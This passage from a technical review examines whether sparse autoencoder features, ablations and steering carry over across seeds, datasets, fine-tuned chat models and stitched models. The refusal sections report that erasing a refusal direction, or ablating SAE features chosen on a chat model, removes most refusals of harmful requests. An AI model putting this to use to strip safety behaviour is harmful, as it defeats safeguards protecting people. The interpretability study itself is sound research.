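Bhalla and colleagues suggest where such groups might come from. Some concepts, such as temperature, colour and the day of the week, vary continuously or in a cycle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for these concepts form curves or surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds. Moving the activations along a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve's shape.

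An SAE could represent a manifold with a small group of features that span the space around it and are active together, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It could instead use many features that each cover a small stretch, which they call tiling. There are many ways to divide a curve into stretches, so two runs could divide it differently and reconstruct it equally well.

They also prove that an ideal encoder would capture a manifold if the reconstruction is accurate, a small group of decoder directions spans the manifold's space, and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a manifold in three dimensions, every pair of directions would need a cosine below 0.2. A large SAE that splits concepts into close variants would violate this condition.

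Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction kept improving even when the group had far more features than capture would require. The SAEs spread each manifold over many partly redundant features, a mixture of capture and tiling that Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

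For example, SAEs can represent years with different features. Most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade. Another SAE could instead represent 1987 with one feature for the late 1980s. The two SAEs might then have no closely matching features for the year, although both identify it.

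Features for the same manifold can also have very different decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature, and tried to recover the groups using five measures of similarity. Decoder cosine and the correlation of activations failed. Measures of which features are active together worked best, including one that estimates how strongly two features promote or suppress each other after accounting for the other features. A team that can't find a counterpart for one feature could use such a measure to look for a group of features that covers the same concept.

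### Evidence that fits these explanations poorly

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features on GPT-2, which is the biggest problem for both the subspace and the manifold explanation. If the shape of GPT-2's activations were enough to make features ambiguous, every kind of SAE should have unstable features. The L1 SAEs' poorer reconstruction can't fully explain why they had so few, because a JumpReLU SAE also had far fewer unstable features than a TopK SAE with the same explained variance.

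The training objective must therefore contribute to the ambiguity. An L1 penalty may remove much of it, as it did for the dominant direction in Delisle and Tan's experiments. In the example of the plane, the penalty would favour the first set of features if most activations pointed at 0°. If the data are spread evenly, both sets have the same average penalty and the ambiguity remains.

Bhalla and colleagues studied five kinds of SAE, including an L1 SAE, and found diluted manifolds on average across all five. If L1 SAEs on Llama are as stable as those on GPT-2, spreading a manifold over many features doesn't by itself make those features vary between runs. Their years example also suggests this, since most of the SAEs divided the years similarly. One could test this directly by training SAEs with several seeds and checking whether features in known manifolds recur less often than other features.

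The manifold explanation also doesn't easily explain what unstable features respond to. It should apply most clearly to concepts such as dates and colours, yet the typical unstable feature in GPT-2 responds to a few letters at the start of a word. Word fragments may form manifolds too, but Bhalla and colleagues' examples don't include them.

On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours were more stable. We would expect the opposite if many features shared a small region that different runs can divide differently.

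Limited space in the dictionary best explains why specific features are rare, and the subspace explanation best explains why they occupy the same region from run to run. Both could be true of the same features. An SAE with too few features to represent thousands of rare word fragments separately might cover the region those fragments share with mixtures of them that depend on its starting weights. Training L1 and TopK SAEs on the same activations would help test this by showing whether the L1 features cover the region where TopK features are unstable.

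## Testing whether an intervention carries over

A team that deletes an SAE feature to change a network's behavior may later retrain the SAE. To test whether the edit still works, the team can delete the matching feature in the new SAE and check whether the network's output changes in the same way. Few studies have done this, and the most direct one uses vision models.

### The output test

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li tested the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. SigLIP was trained on images paired with text. A vision encoder cuts an image into patches and computes a vector, also called a token, for each patch. Other programs use the final vectors to classify or search for images.

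Li studied three settings, each with a different combination of encoder, layer and dictionary size. In each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, varying the starting weights and the data order between them. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and used Hungarian matching on the decoder directions to find their partners in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

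The test of a pair has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on 500 images that played no part in training the SAEs, and record its output.
2. Subtract the first feature's contribution from every token at the SAE's layer, run the later layers, and record the change in the output, $\delta$.
3. Do the same with the matched feature, using the second SAE's own encoder to compute its activations. Call this change $\delta'$.
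4. Compare the two changes.

The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over all the images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change.

If the matched feature has no effect, the error is 1. If its effect has the right direction but half the size, the error is 0.25, which just passes. Two effects of equal size pass if the angle between them is at most 29°. The measure isn't symmetric, because it divides by the size of the first effect. If the half-size effect comes first instead, the error is 1 and the pair fails.

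### Controls

Li checked the test on two kinds of altered copies of each SAE. In the first, Li renumbered and rescaled the features without changing what they contribute, and every pair passed. In the second, each feature kept its decoder direction but received another feature's encoder weights. None of these pairs passed, even though their decoder cosine is exactly 1.

Three controls measured how often pairs pass by chance:

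- Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.
- In two of the settings, Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed.
- Li kept the real SAEs but swapped the partners of 128 features in each setting. None of the 4,608 swapped pairs passed, compared with 640 of the 1,536 correct pairs.

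A pass is therefore strong evidence that the second SAE learned a real counterpart.

### How many ablations carried over

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
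| Strong matches that pass | 304 (59%) | 1,057 (79%) | 1,790 (89%) |
| Weak matches | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Weak matches that pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A match is strong if its decoder and encoder cosines both exceed 0.7, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for shared features. In these three settings, no weak match passed the ablation test, but many strong matches failed it, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2 layer 6. In each setting, the share of strong matches was 8 to 11 percentage points higher than the share of ablations that carried over.

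The bound of 0.25 is somewhat arbitrary, but the choice doesn't affect the order of the settings. At DINOv2 layer 6, 7.5% of pairs would pass with a bound of 0.1 and 16% with a bound of 0.5. For the small SAEs at DINOv2 layer 11, the figures are 61% and 75%. The results also held on 500 new images and with a second sample of features.

The large differences between settings fit the pattern for shared features. Li designed the test on SAEs with 6,144 features at DINOv2 layer 11, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised the pass rate to 70%. At layer 6, the SAEs used 552 features per token, 9% of the dictionary, so the 12% pass rate may be too low an estimate for sparser SAEs.

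Features that passed with one SAE tended to pass with all of them. Of 640 sampled features, 50, 211 and 368 passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every feature had the same chance of passing each time, we would expect about 0, 19 and 153 to do so. A team that tests a feature against a few retrained SAEs can therefore learn a good deal about how it will do in another.

In nine of ten SAEs at DINOv2 layer 6 and on SigLIP, the features that passed everywhere also explained more of the variance than random sets of the same size. The pattern was much weaker for the small SAEs.

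Li also tested whether features that pass keep their labels, naming features after the objects that activate them. The test was inconclusive because more than nine in ten features got no name. When both features in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 passing pairs, but also in 29 of 30 failing ones. A label may therefore carry over even when an ablation doesn't, but the named features are too few and too unusual to establish this.

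### Replacing one feature with several

A feature without a good match might correspond to a combination of features in the other SAE. Li tried two ways of building such combinations. Greedy selection adds features one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that brings the total closest to the original feature's contribution. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE.

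Neither greedy selection nor ridge regression made many weak matches pass. Of the 2,048, 1,222 and 544 weak matches in the three settings, greedy selection made 0, 0 and 5 pass, and ridge regression made 2, 4 and 11 pass. For most weak matches, greedy selection added no features because none brought the total noticeably closer.

This is consistent with the idea that unstable features are different descriptions of the same subspace, because that idea doesn't predict that single features can be replaced. In the earlier example of the plane, one SAE has features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other has features at 60°, 180° and 300°. For an activation pointing at 60°, the first SAE uses its 0° and 120° features equally, while the second uses only its 60° feature. Ablating the 0° feature removes a vector at 0°. No weighted sum of the second SAE's contributions can reproduce this, because its only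 active feature contributes a vector at 60°.

Ablating all three features removes the same vector in both SAEs. An edit to a whole group of features might therefore carry over even if edits to its individual features don't. Li didn't test this, because the original edit always removed just one feature.

### Comparing the edits before the later layers run

The output test requires running the later layers for every ablation. A method that takes less compute compares what the two features contribute at the layer where the SAEs are applied. Li calls the result the layer error.

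On a given token, the first feature contributes its activation $z$ times its decoder direction $d$, and the matched feature contributes $z'd'$. Both directions have length one, so the squared distance between the contributions is

$$\lVert z'd' - z\,d \rVert^2 = z^2 + z'^2 - 2zz'(d \cdot d')$$

Adding this up over all tokens and dividing by the sum of $z^2$ gives the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

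- The **1** is the size of the first feature's contribution. If the matched feature never fires, this is the whole error.
- The ratio ***r*** compares the overall strength of the matched feature's activations with that of the first feature's. The term $r^2$ is what the matched ablation removes.
- The decoder cosine ***c*** measures whether the two features point in the same direction.
- The activation cosine ***ρ*** measures whether they are active on the same tokens in the same proportions. It resembles a correlation but doesn't subtract the means.

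The last term, $2rc\rho$, is the overlap between the two contributions, and it has to be large to cancel the first two terms. The layer rule predicts that a pair will pass the output test if its layer error is at most 0.25.

A pair with $c = 0.97$ and $r = 1$ passes if $\rho = 0.95$, because the layer error is $2 - 2 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 = 0.157$. If $\rho = 0.90$, the error is 0.254 and the pair just fails. A small change in when the features fire can therefore determine whether the pair passes, even if their directions are nearly identical.

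### Why a cosine of 0.7 is too low

To find the lowest layer error that a pair can have for given values of $c$ and $\rho$, set the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero:

$$2r - 2c\rho = 0, \quad \text{so } r = c\rho$$

Substituting this back gives a minimum of

$$1 - (c\rho)^2$$

The layer error can be at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.866. Since $\rho$ can't exceed 1, the decoder cosine $c$ must also be at least 0.866. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 0.51, so it can't pass the layer rule even if the two features fire on exactly the same tokens.

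Many studies nevertheless count features as shared if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold may be reasonable for labels, but it is too lenient for predicting whether an ablation carries over. It does little harm in practice if few features have similarities between 0.7 and 0.866.

The minimum is at $r = c\rho$, which is below 1, so the rule allows a larger difference in strength when the matched feature is the weaker one. With $c = 0.97$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the matched feature's activations can be up to 39% weaker than the first feature's but only 24% stronger.

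The limit of 0.866 applies only to the layer rule. Later layers can shrink a difference, and some pairs with a layer error above 0.25 passed the output test. For one such pair at DINOv2 layer 6, the error fell from 0.33 at the edited layer to 0.24 at the output. For a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 to pass, later layers would have to cut its error by at least half. The largest cut among the eight pairs Li followed through the network was about a third.

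### How well the cheaper rules work

Li compared the layer rule with a cosine rule that uses only the SAEs' weights. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71, the thresholds that worked best in the development setting. The table shows the number of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs, scored on new images.

| Rule | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
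|---|---|---|---|
| Layer error | 42 | 27 | 28 |
| Layer error with *c* set to 1 | 33 | 54 | 37 |
| Activation cosine *ρ* only | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| Strength ratio *r* only | 1,102 | 594 | 328 |
| Decoder and encoder cosines | 65 | 56 | 81 |

The layer rule is wrong on fewer than 2% of pairs, partly because most pairs are easy to predict. At DINOv2 layer 6, predicting that every pair fails would be wrong on only 12%. Li added the layer rule after seeing the results of the output test, but the rule was still ahead on a second sample of features.

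The activation cosine alone did about as well as the two weight cosines on SigLIP and better on DINOv2. Hungarian matching had already partly used decoder directions to choose the partner, so whether the pair fired on the same tokens added the most information.

Wrongly accepting a pair is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because a wrong rejection only loses a usable match, while a wrong acceptance could lead the team to trust an edit that does something different in the new SAE. The layer rule wrongly accepted 8, 18 and 11 pairs in the three settings. The clearest case was a pair at DINOv2 layer 11 with a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45. The gap between the two errors persisted on a third set of images, so the later layers do amplify the difference between those two features.

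At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer rule added about 0.01 seconds per pair, and the output test added about one second. Checking all 6,144 pairs from two SAEs would take about a minute with the rule and a few hours with the test. Li recommends screening pairs with the layer rule and running the output test on the edits that matter.

### Ablations in language models

No published study seems to have run a test like Li's on language models, ablating matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds and comparing the effects. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* masked groups of features within one SAE, so its results don't show whether masking their counterparts in another SAE would have the same effect.

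The closest test is in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studies features that respond to a single token, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. Two SAEs on the same layer may both have a feature for the same token, so the token can be used to match features between them.

Ablating such features usually lowered the model's score for their token. The effect was significant in 178 of the 208 layers tested, which covered several models and kinds of SAE. So the general claim that these features support their token holds across SAEs.

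The size and reach of the effect were less consistent. Cho and colleagues compared 474 matched pairs of features on Gemma-2-2B, with one feature in each pair from a Gemma Scope SAE and the other from another developer's BatchTopK SAE. They counted the later layers at which ablating each feature significantly disturbed a readout of the token, and treated the two features as agreeing if their counts differed by at most two.

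| Type of token | Pairs | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 183 | 93% |
| Content words | 202 | 48% |
| Function words | 85 | 29% |
| All, including 4 numbers | 474 | 62% |

Ablating one feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's score by 0.38 in the Gemma Scope SAE, while ablating its counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE lowered it by 2.72. If two ablations change the output in the same direction but one effect is seven times as large, they fail Li's test in either order. Cho and colleagues suggest that several features can jointly represent a common word, and that different SAEs split the representation differently. Code tokens are used more narrowly, which may leave less room for variation.

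Sparsity also affected how much ablating a feature lowered the token's score. In TopK SAEs on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average drop fell from 0.152 with 25 active features to 0.036 with 100. In JumpReLU SAEs, it stayed near 0.04 at every sparsity level. If a team retrains a TopK SAE with a larger *k*, ablating a single feature should therefore have less effect, even if the feature keeps its meaning.

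We can't infer from these results how well ablations carry over between seeds. The SAEs in the 474 pairs differed in architecture, size and training recipe, so SAEs that differ only in seed might disagree less. On the other hand, agreeing on the number of disturbed layers is much easier than passing Li's test, because two ablations could disturb the same number of layers in different ways. Features for single tokens are also unusually easy to match.

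### Steering with a matched feature

Steering usually means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations. If the amount is fixed in advance, the encoder plays no part, so it doesn't matter whether the two features fire on the same tokens. Li didn't test steering, but the layer error is easy to adapt. With unit directions and equal strength, both $r$ and $\rho$ equal 1, and the error becomes

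$$2 - 2c$$

This error is at most 0.25 if the decoder cosine is at least 0.875. A pair with a cosine of 0.97 has an error of only 0.06, however differently the two features fire. The altered SAEs whose features had the wrong encoder weights would pass perfectly, although none of their ablations passed. Steering should therefore carry over more easily than ablation at the layer where the edit happens. Later layers may still respond differently, especially when strong steering pushes the activations outside their normal range.

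Matching features by their labels or activations is riskier for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that a feature's influence on the output predicts how well it steers, while the inputs that activate it predict very little. So two features with the same label could differ in how well they steer.

### Predicting side effects in advance

Steering experiments have tested a different kind of transfer, which is whether a method for choosing good features in one SAE also works in another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured two side effects of steering 300 features in each of four combinations of model and SAE. The first, consistency, is the degree to which steering changes the model's predictions in the same direction in different contexts. The second, spread, is the number of features in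 a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the predictions.

Duan then tried to predict these side effects from statistics that can be computed without steering. These included decoder crowding (how close a feature's nearest neighbours are) and the direct effect of the feature's direction on the scores for the next token. The gain in the table is the improvement in rank correlation over predictions from activation frequency alone, averaged over eight measures of steering effects.

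| Model and SAE | Gain | Leading single predictor | Better in features picked as "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ReLU | 0.39 | Decoder crowding | Consistency and spread |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.42 | Direct effect on scores | Consistency |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | 0.19 | Length of encoder direction | Spread, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TopK | 0.45 | Direct effect on scores | Spread |

Duan concludes that the method transfers but the particular predictor doesn't. Fitting a model to these statistics helped every time, but the most useful statistic and the side effect that improved both changed. The method transfers only in a limited sense, because Duan fitted a new model in each case. A team with a new SAE would still have to steer a few hundred features to learn which statistics matter.

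The four cases differ in both the language model and the SAE, so we can't tell from them which one changes the best predictor. Duan partly addressed this by replacing the Llama SAEs, which had about 32,000 features, with SAEs four times as large. The average gain fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. The direct effect on scores still predicted how many later features would change, with a correlation of 0.39 instead of 0.46. So on a single model, a predictor may remain useful when the dictionary size changes.

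But picking clean features worked less well in the larger SAEs. With the full set of statistics, neither side effect improved significantly. The groups had only 25 features each, so chance may explain part of the difference. Duan also didn't match features between the two sizes, so the comparison doesn't show whether steering with a feature's counterpart has the same effect.

Crowding, or how close a feature's neighbours are, has held up more widely as a predictor, though of a different outcome. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering with a feature it took to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. More crowded features needed less steering on Llama-3.1-8B and on two sizes of Gemma 2, including with two dictionary sizes on the smaller Gemma. The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55 at its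 strongest and about −0.2 on Llama. On Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could reach the target but not how much steering it needed. The relationship also disappeared in a very late layer of the smaller Gemma model.

These findings are compatible with Duan's. Steering along one direction also pushes the activations along similar directions. If those directions also promote refusal, less steering is enough, but the overlap can disturb other features.

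Khan and colleagues also found that a larger dictionary required about the same strength. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached the target in an SAE with about 16,000 features, and 89 of 100 did in one with about 65,000. The average strength was 3.39 in both. They chose the features separately in each SAE, so this is transfer only in the weak sense.

### Circuits

For a circuit, the links between features must carry over too. If ablating feature A lowers the activation of feature B in a later layer, ablating A's match should lower the activation of B's match. The output test can't establish this, because two ablations could have similar effects on the output through different intermediate features. A direct test would require SAEs trained with several seeds at both layers, and compare the strength of each link in the original circuit with that of the link between the matched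 features. No such test seems to have been published for language models, and the circuit experiments with semantic optimal transport didn't compare seeds.

Researchers often build circuits from the features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports how many transcoder features recur between seeds at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In most configurations, more than half of the shared features corresponded to individual neurons of the original MLP. The largest transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 recurred, roughly matching the original MLP's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

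A circuit that uses only recurring transcoder features might therefore consist largely of neurons. It would have a good chance of reappearing with another seed, but researchers could have found much of it without training a transcoder.

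## Testing transfer to new data and changed models

A finding made with an SAE can fail even if the SAE stays the same. If someone fine-tunes the network or gives it a different kind of text, the same features may fire in different places or have different effects. The shared fraction is a poor measure of this risk because it compares two SAEs, and only one is involved here.

### Keeping the SAE or training a new one

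Researchers can test whether a feature transfers to new text or a changed network by applying the same SAE. The feature keeps its encoder and decoder directions, so they only have to check whether it still fires on the same concept and has the same effect. Alternatively, they can train a new SAE on the new activations and look for a matching feature.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose an SAE trained on web text has a feature for legal citations. That feature might fire correctly on citations in court opinions even if an SAE trained on court opinions has a separate feature for each court and no close counterpart to it. A feature might also recur in every retrained SAE but fail to fire when its concept appears in an unfamiliar form.

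### Reconstructing other datasets

In tests on 10,000 sequences from each corpus, Cho's GPT-2 SAEs reconstructed activations from other corpora reasonably well, although few features matched between SAEs trained on different corpora. Cho suggested that different sets of features can combine to represent the same activations.

That is encouraging for findings about reconstruction as a whole, but an average can hide the failure of a single important feature, as it could in the masking test on GPT-2.

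### Refusal and the training text

A general SAE can represent some concepts poorly, such as refusal. Earlier work found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Erasing the direction prevents refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tried to reconstruct the refusal direction from a few SAE features in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They could not find a sparse, interpretable reconstruction using an SAE trained on the Pile, a large general corpus. Its most relevant feature was too coarse, and steering with it worked less well than steering with the refusal direction. A second SAE, trained on chat data, reconstructed the direction better and had more useful refusal features. Both SAEs were trained on activations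 from the same chat model, so the difference came from the training text.

Here the features specific to one dictionary do seem to matter, since the chat SAE had refusal features that the general SAE didn't. But Kissane and colleagues note that the general SAE may have spread the concept over many features instead of missing it. If so, intervening on more of those features might still have worked.

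### Answerability

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies a single concept across different kinds of text. The concept is answerability, or whether a model can recognise that a question has an answer. The study used existing Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model.

Heindrich and colleagues recorded each feature's activation on the last token of a prompt and used cross-validation to find the features that best predicted answerability. They fitted a classifier with just a scale and a bias to each of these features, then tested it on other datasets. For comparison, they trained linear probes, classifiers that use the whole activation vector. The linear probes were 85% to 90% accurate on the question-answering dataset that supplied the training examples.

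The linear probes outperformed the SAE features within that dataset. On other datasets, the features transferred inconsistently, and the accuracy of the linear probes also varied widely. Since the linear probes don't use an SAE, the SAE can't be the only cause of poor transfer. A classifier trained on one dataset can learn that dataset's quirks, and choosing the best of 131,000 features can also select one that fits those quirks.

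The study can't show whether features that recur across SAEs generalise better than configuration-specific ones. Researchers could test this by estimating how likely each feature is to reappear across SAEs and comparing that probability with the feature's accuracy on new datasets.

### From base models to chat models

Developers usually turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on instructions and human feedback. In a 2024 forum post, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on a base model can often reconstruct the activations of its chat version. Whether an SAE transfers depends on the model and on how much fine-tuning changes its activations.

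Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, extended this test to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with three layers in each. Their TopK SAEs had 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token, and learned from 2 billion tokens of general text. Galichin and colleagues changed the data and the model separately:

1. They ran the base model on general text, as in training.
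2. They ran the base model on chat conversations, which changed only the text.
3. They ran the chat model on the same kind of conversations, which added the effect of fine-tuning.

The change of text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and the change of model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the new text. The base SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat model. The chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the gap might have been larger with equal training. Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are relative increases or percentage points. If they are percentage points, the loss is much larger.

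The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data, which would make the base and chat versions more alike.

### Features that drift

Good reconstruction could mean only that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. To check, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same text and kept only the tokens whose two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer.

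On these tokens, they compared the SAE's squared error on the chat activation with the squared distance between the chat and base activations:

$$\frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. Because it was below 1, the SAE must have captured some of what fine-tuning had changed.

It did so with different features. The number of features active in both versions, divided by the number active in at least one, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features in each version, about 18 to 67 were the same. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay useful but fine-tuning changes when they fire.

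The overlap figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. The tokens were selected because their activations differed, and in a TopK SAE even a modest change in activation can replace many weakly active features. Comparing pairs of activations from the same model that differ by the same amount would show how much of the change in features is specific to fine-tuning.

The refusal experiment gives more direct evidence. On Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues used the base SAE to find the 64 features whose average activation increased most from harmless to harmful requests. They made one list from the chat model's activations and another from the base model's, and only five features appeared in both. They then approximated the refusal direction with a weighted sum of each list's decoder directions and tested both approximations in the chat model.

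| Source of the 64 features | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Without ablation, all the responses to harmful requests were safe. Ablating the features chosen on the chat model therefore removed most refusals, even though the SAE had never been trained on a chat model. This worked about as well as ablating the true refusal direction, although the cosine similarity with that direction was only 0.51.

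So a team could keep its base SAE after fine-tuning but would need to identify the relevant features again. A list of "harmful request" features compiled using the base model would have missed most of those that control refusal. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the chat model's had its usual conversation markers and the base model's were in a plain format.

Both lists came from the same SAE, so mismatched dictionaries can't have caused this drift. The study doesn't show whether features that would recur in a retrained SAE drift less than the rest.

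### Stitching two models together

Each model has its own coordinates, so an SAE trained on one can't be used directly on another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues addressed this by learning to translate activations between a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

They ran both models on the same text and fitted two affine maps, one in each direction:

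$$T_\uparrow(h) = M_\uparrow h + c_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h) = M_\downarrow h + c_\downarrow$$

$T_\uparrow$ predicts the larger model's activation from the smaller one's, and $T_\downarrow$ does the reverse. Training minimises the squared error of both predictions, with a penalty if translating an activation to the other model and back doesn't return the original.

To apply the small model's SAE to the large model, they translate an activation down, run the SAE, and translate the output back up. All of this amounts to a new SAE on the large model. Feature $i$ gets the encoder and decoder directions

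$$e_i' = M_\downarrow^{\top} e_i, \qquad d_i' = M_\uparrow\, d_i$$

and the constants $c_\downarrow$ and $c_\uparrow$ only change the biases. Each feature keeps its number, so there is no matching to do.

The new SAE reconstructs the large model's activations much less well than the original SAE reconstructs the small model's.

| Models | Unexplained variance, small model | Unexplained variance, large model |
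|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 42% |

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M has 768, so the translated decoder directions lie in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions, and the SAE can't reconstruct variation outside it. The maps also lose information. When Gemma-2-9B continued from translated Gemma-2-2B activations, its prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 when it ran normally and 2.52 for the smaller model.

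These results don't isolate the effect of specific features. The large model may represent concepts that the small one lacks, the map may translate some directions badly, and the small model's SAE may have missed features that another seed would have found. Repeating the transfer with several SAEs for the small model would help separate the last possibility from the others.

### Training from a transferred SAE

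Even an imperfect transferred SAE is a useful starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, SAEs trained from the transferred weights reached around 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than SAEs trained from random weights. Fitting the maps took about 1% as much computation as a full SAE training run.

The saving applies only if the small model's SAE has already been trained and the activations are already stored. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more compute than it saves. The new SAE also tends to inherit dead features, although Chen and colleagues had turned off the part of training that normally revives them.

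Features initialized from transferred weights moved less during training than randomly initialized ones. Teams using this method should therefore be cautious about treating agreement between the two SAEs as evidence that both models learned the same features.

### Transferring classifiers and steering vectors

Chen and colleagues also transferred classifiers that used 1 to 50 SAE features from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and tested them on eight tasks. When they kept the features but refitted the classifiers' weights on the larger model, the classifiers were almost as accurate as ones based on the larger model's own SAE. Without refitting, the classifiers still beat random features on most tasks, but they did poorly at recognising programming languages and human languages.

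Refitting the classifier fixed those failures without changing the features, so the features must already have carried the necessary information, and the problem must have been how the classifier weighted their activations.

They built a steering direction for each of 20 languages from the difference between average activations on that language and on English. They then measured how often the steered Gemma models answered ordinary English prompts in the target language.

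| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Transfer worked well for German and hardly at all for Latvian. Languages that are more common in web text tended to transfer better. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on mostly English web text, which may have contained too few examples of the rarer languages. In French, the transferred vector worked far better on the 9B model than the model's own vector, so the "own vector" results aren't always an upper limit on how well transfer can work.

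These steering vectors came directly from activations, so SAE features specific to one dictionary can't explain the failures. The same applies to vectors for following formatting instructions, which transferred less well than language vectors. Chen and colleagues suspect that the maps handled chat markers badly because these don't occur in ordinary web text.

### Which features transfer worse

To find out what kinds of SAE feature transfer best, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They called a feature structural if it fired on all six versions of a sentence, and semantic otherwise.

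They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the correct next token's score by multiplying the feature's activation by its direct effect on that score. They measured transfer by the correlation between these contributions in the two models.

For the GPT-2 models, structural features transferred more consistently than semantic features, which made up most of both the best and the worst transfers. The larger model may use its extra dimensions for more specific meanings while representing basic grammar and punctuation in much the same way as the smaller one. Reusing a semantic label without testing it is therefore riskier than reusing a structural one, although many semantic features transfer very well.

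Chen and colleagues also followed a few features with known functions. One reduced an attention head's focus on the first token. After transfer to the larger model, it still had this effect, but it also had a new one, increasing another head's focus on that token.

Some of the semantic features that transferred poorly may have been specific to that SAE, but the study didn't check whether they recurred in an SAE trained with another seed.

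### The rotation argument

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that models that differ only in their training seed can be aligned by rotation alone, without the stretching that an affine map also allows. McCann studied nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds and a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets.

McCann first applied one model's SAE, unchanged, to another model's activations at the same layer. On the Pythia models, the average explained variance ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11, depending on the layer. A negative value means the SAE's reconstruction was less accurate than using the average activation for every input. An output with the same variance as the activations but no relation to them would give −1.

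The next step was to run both models on the same text and find the rotation that best aligned their activations. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ hold the centred activations of the first and second model, this rotation is

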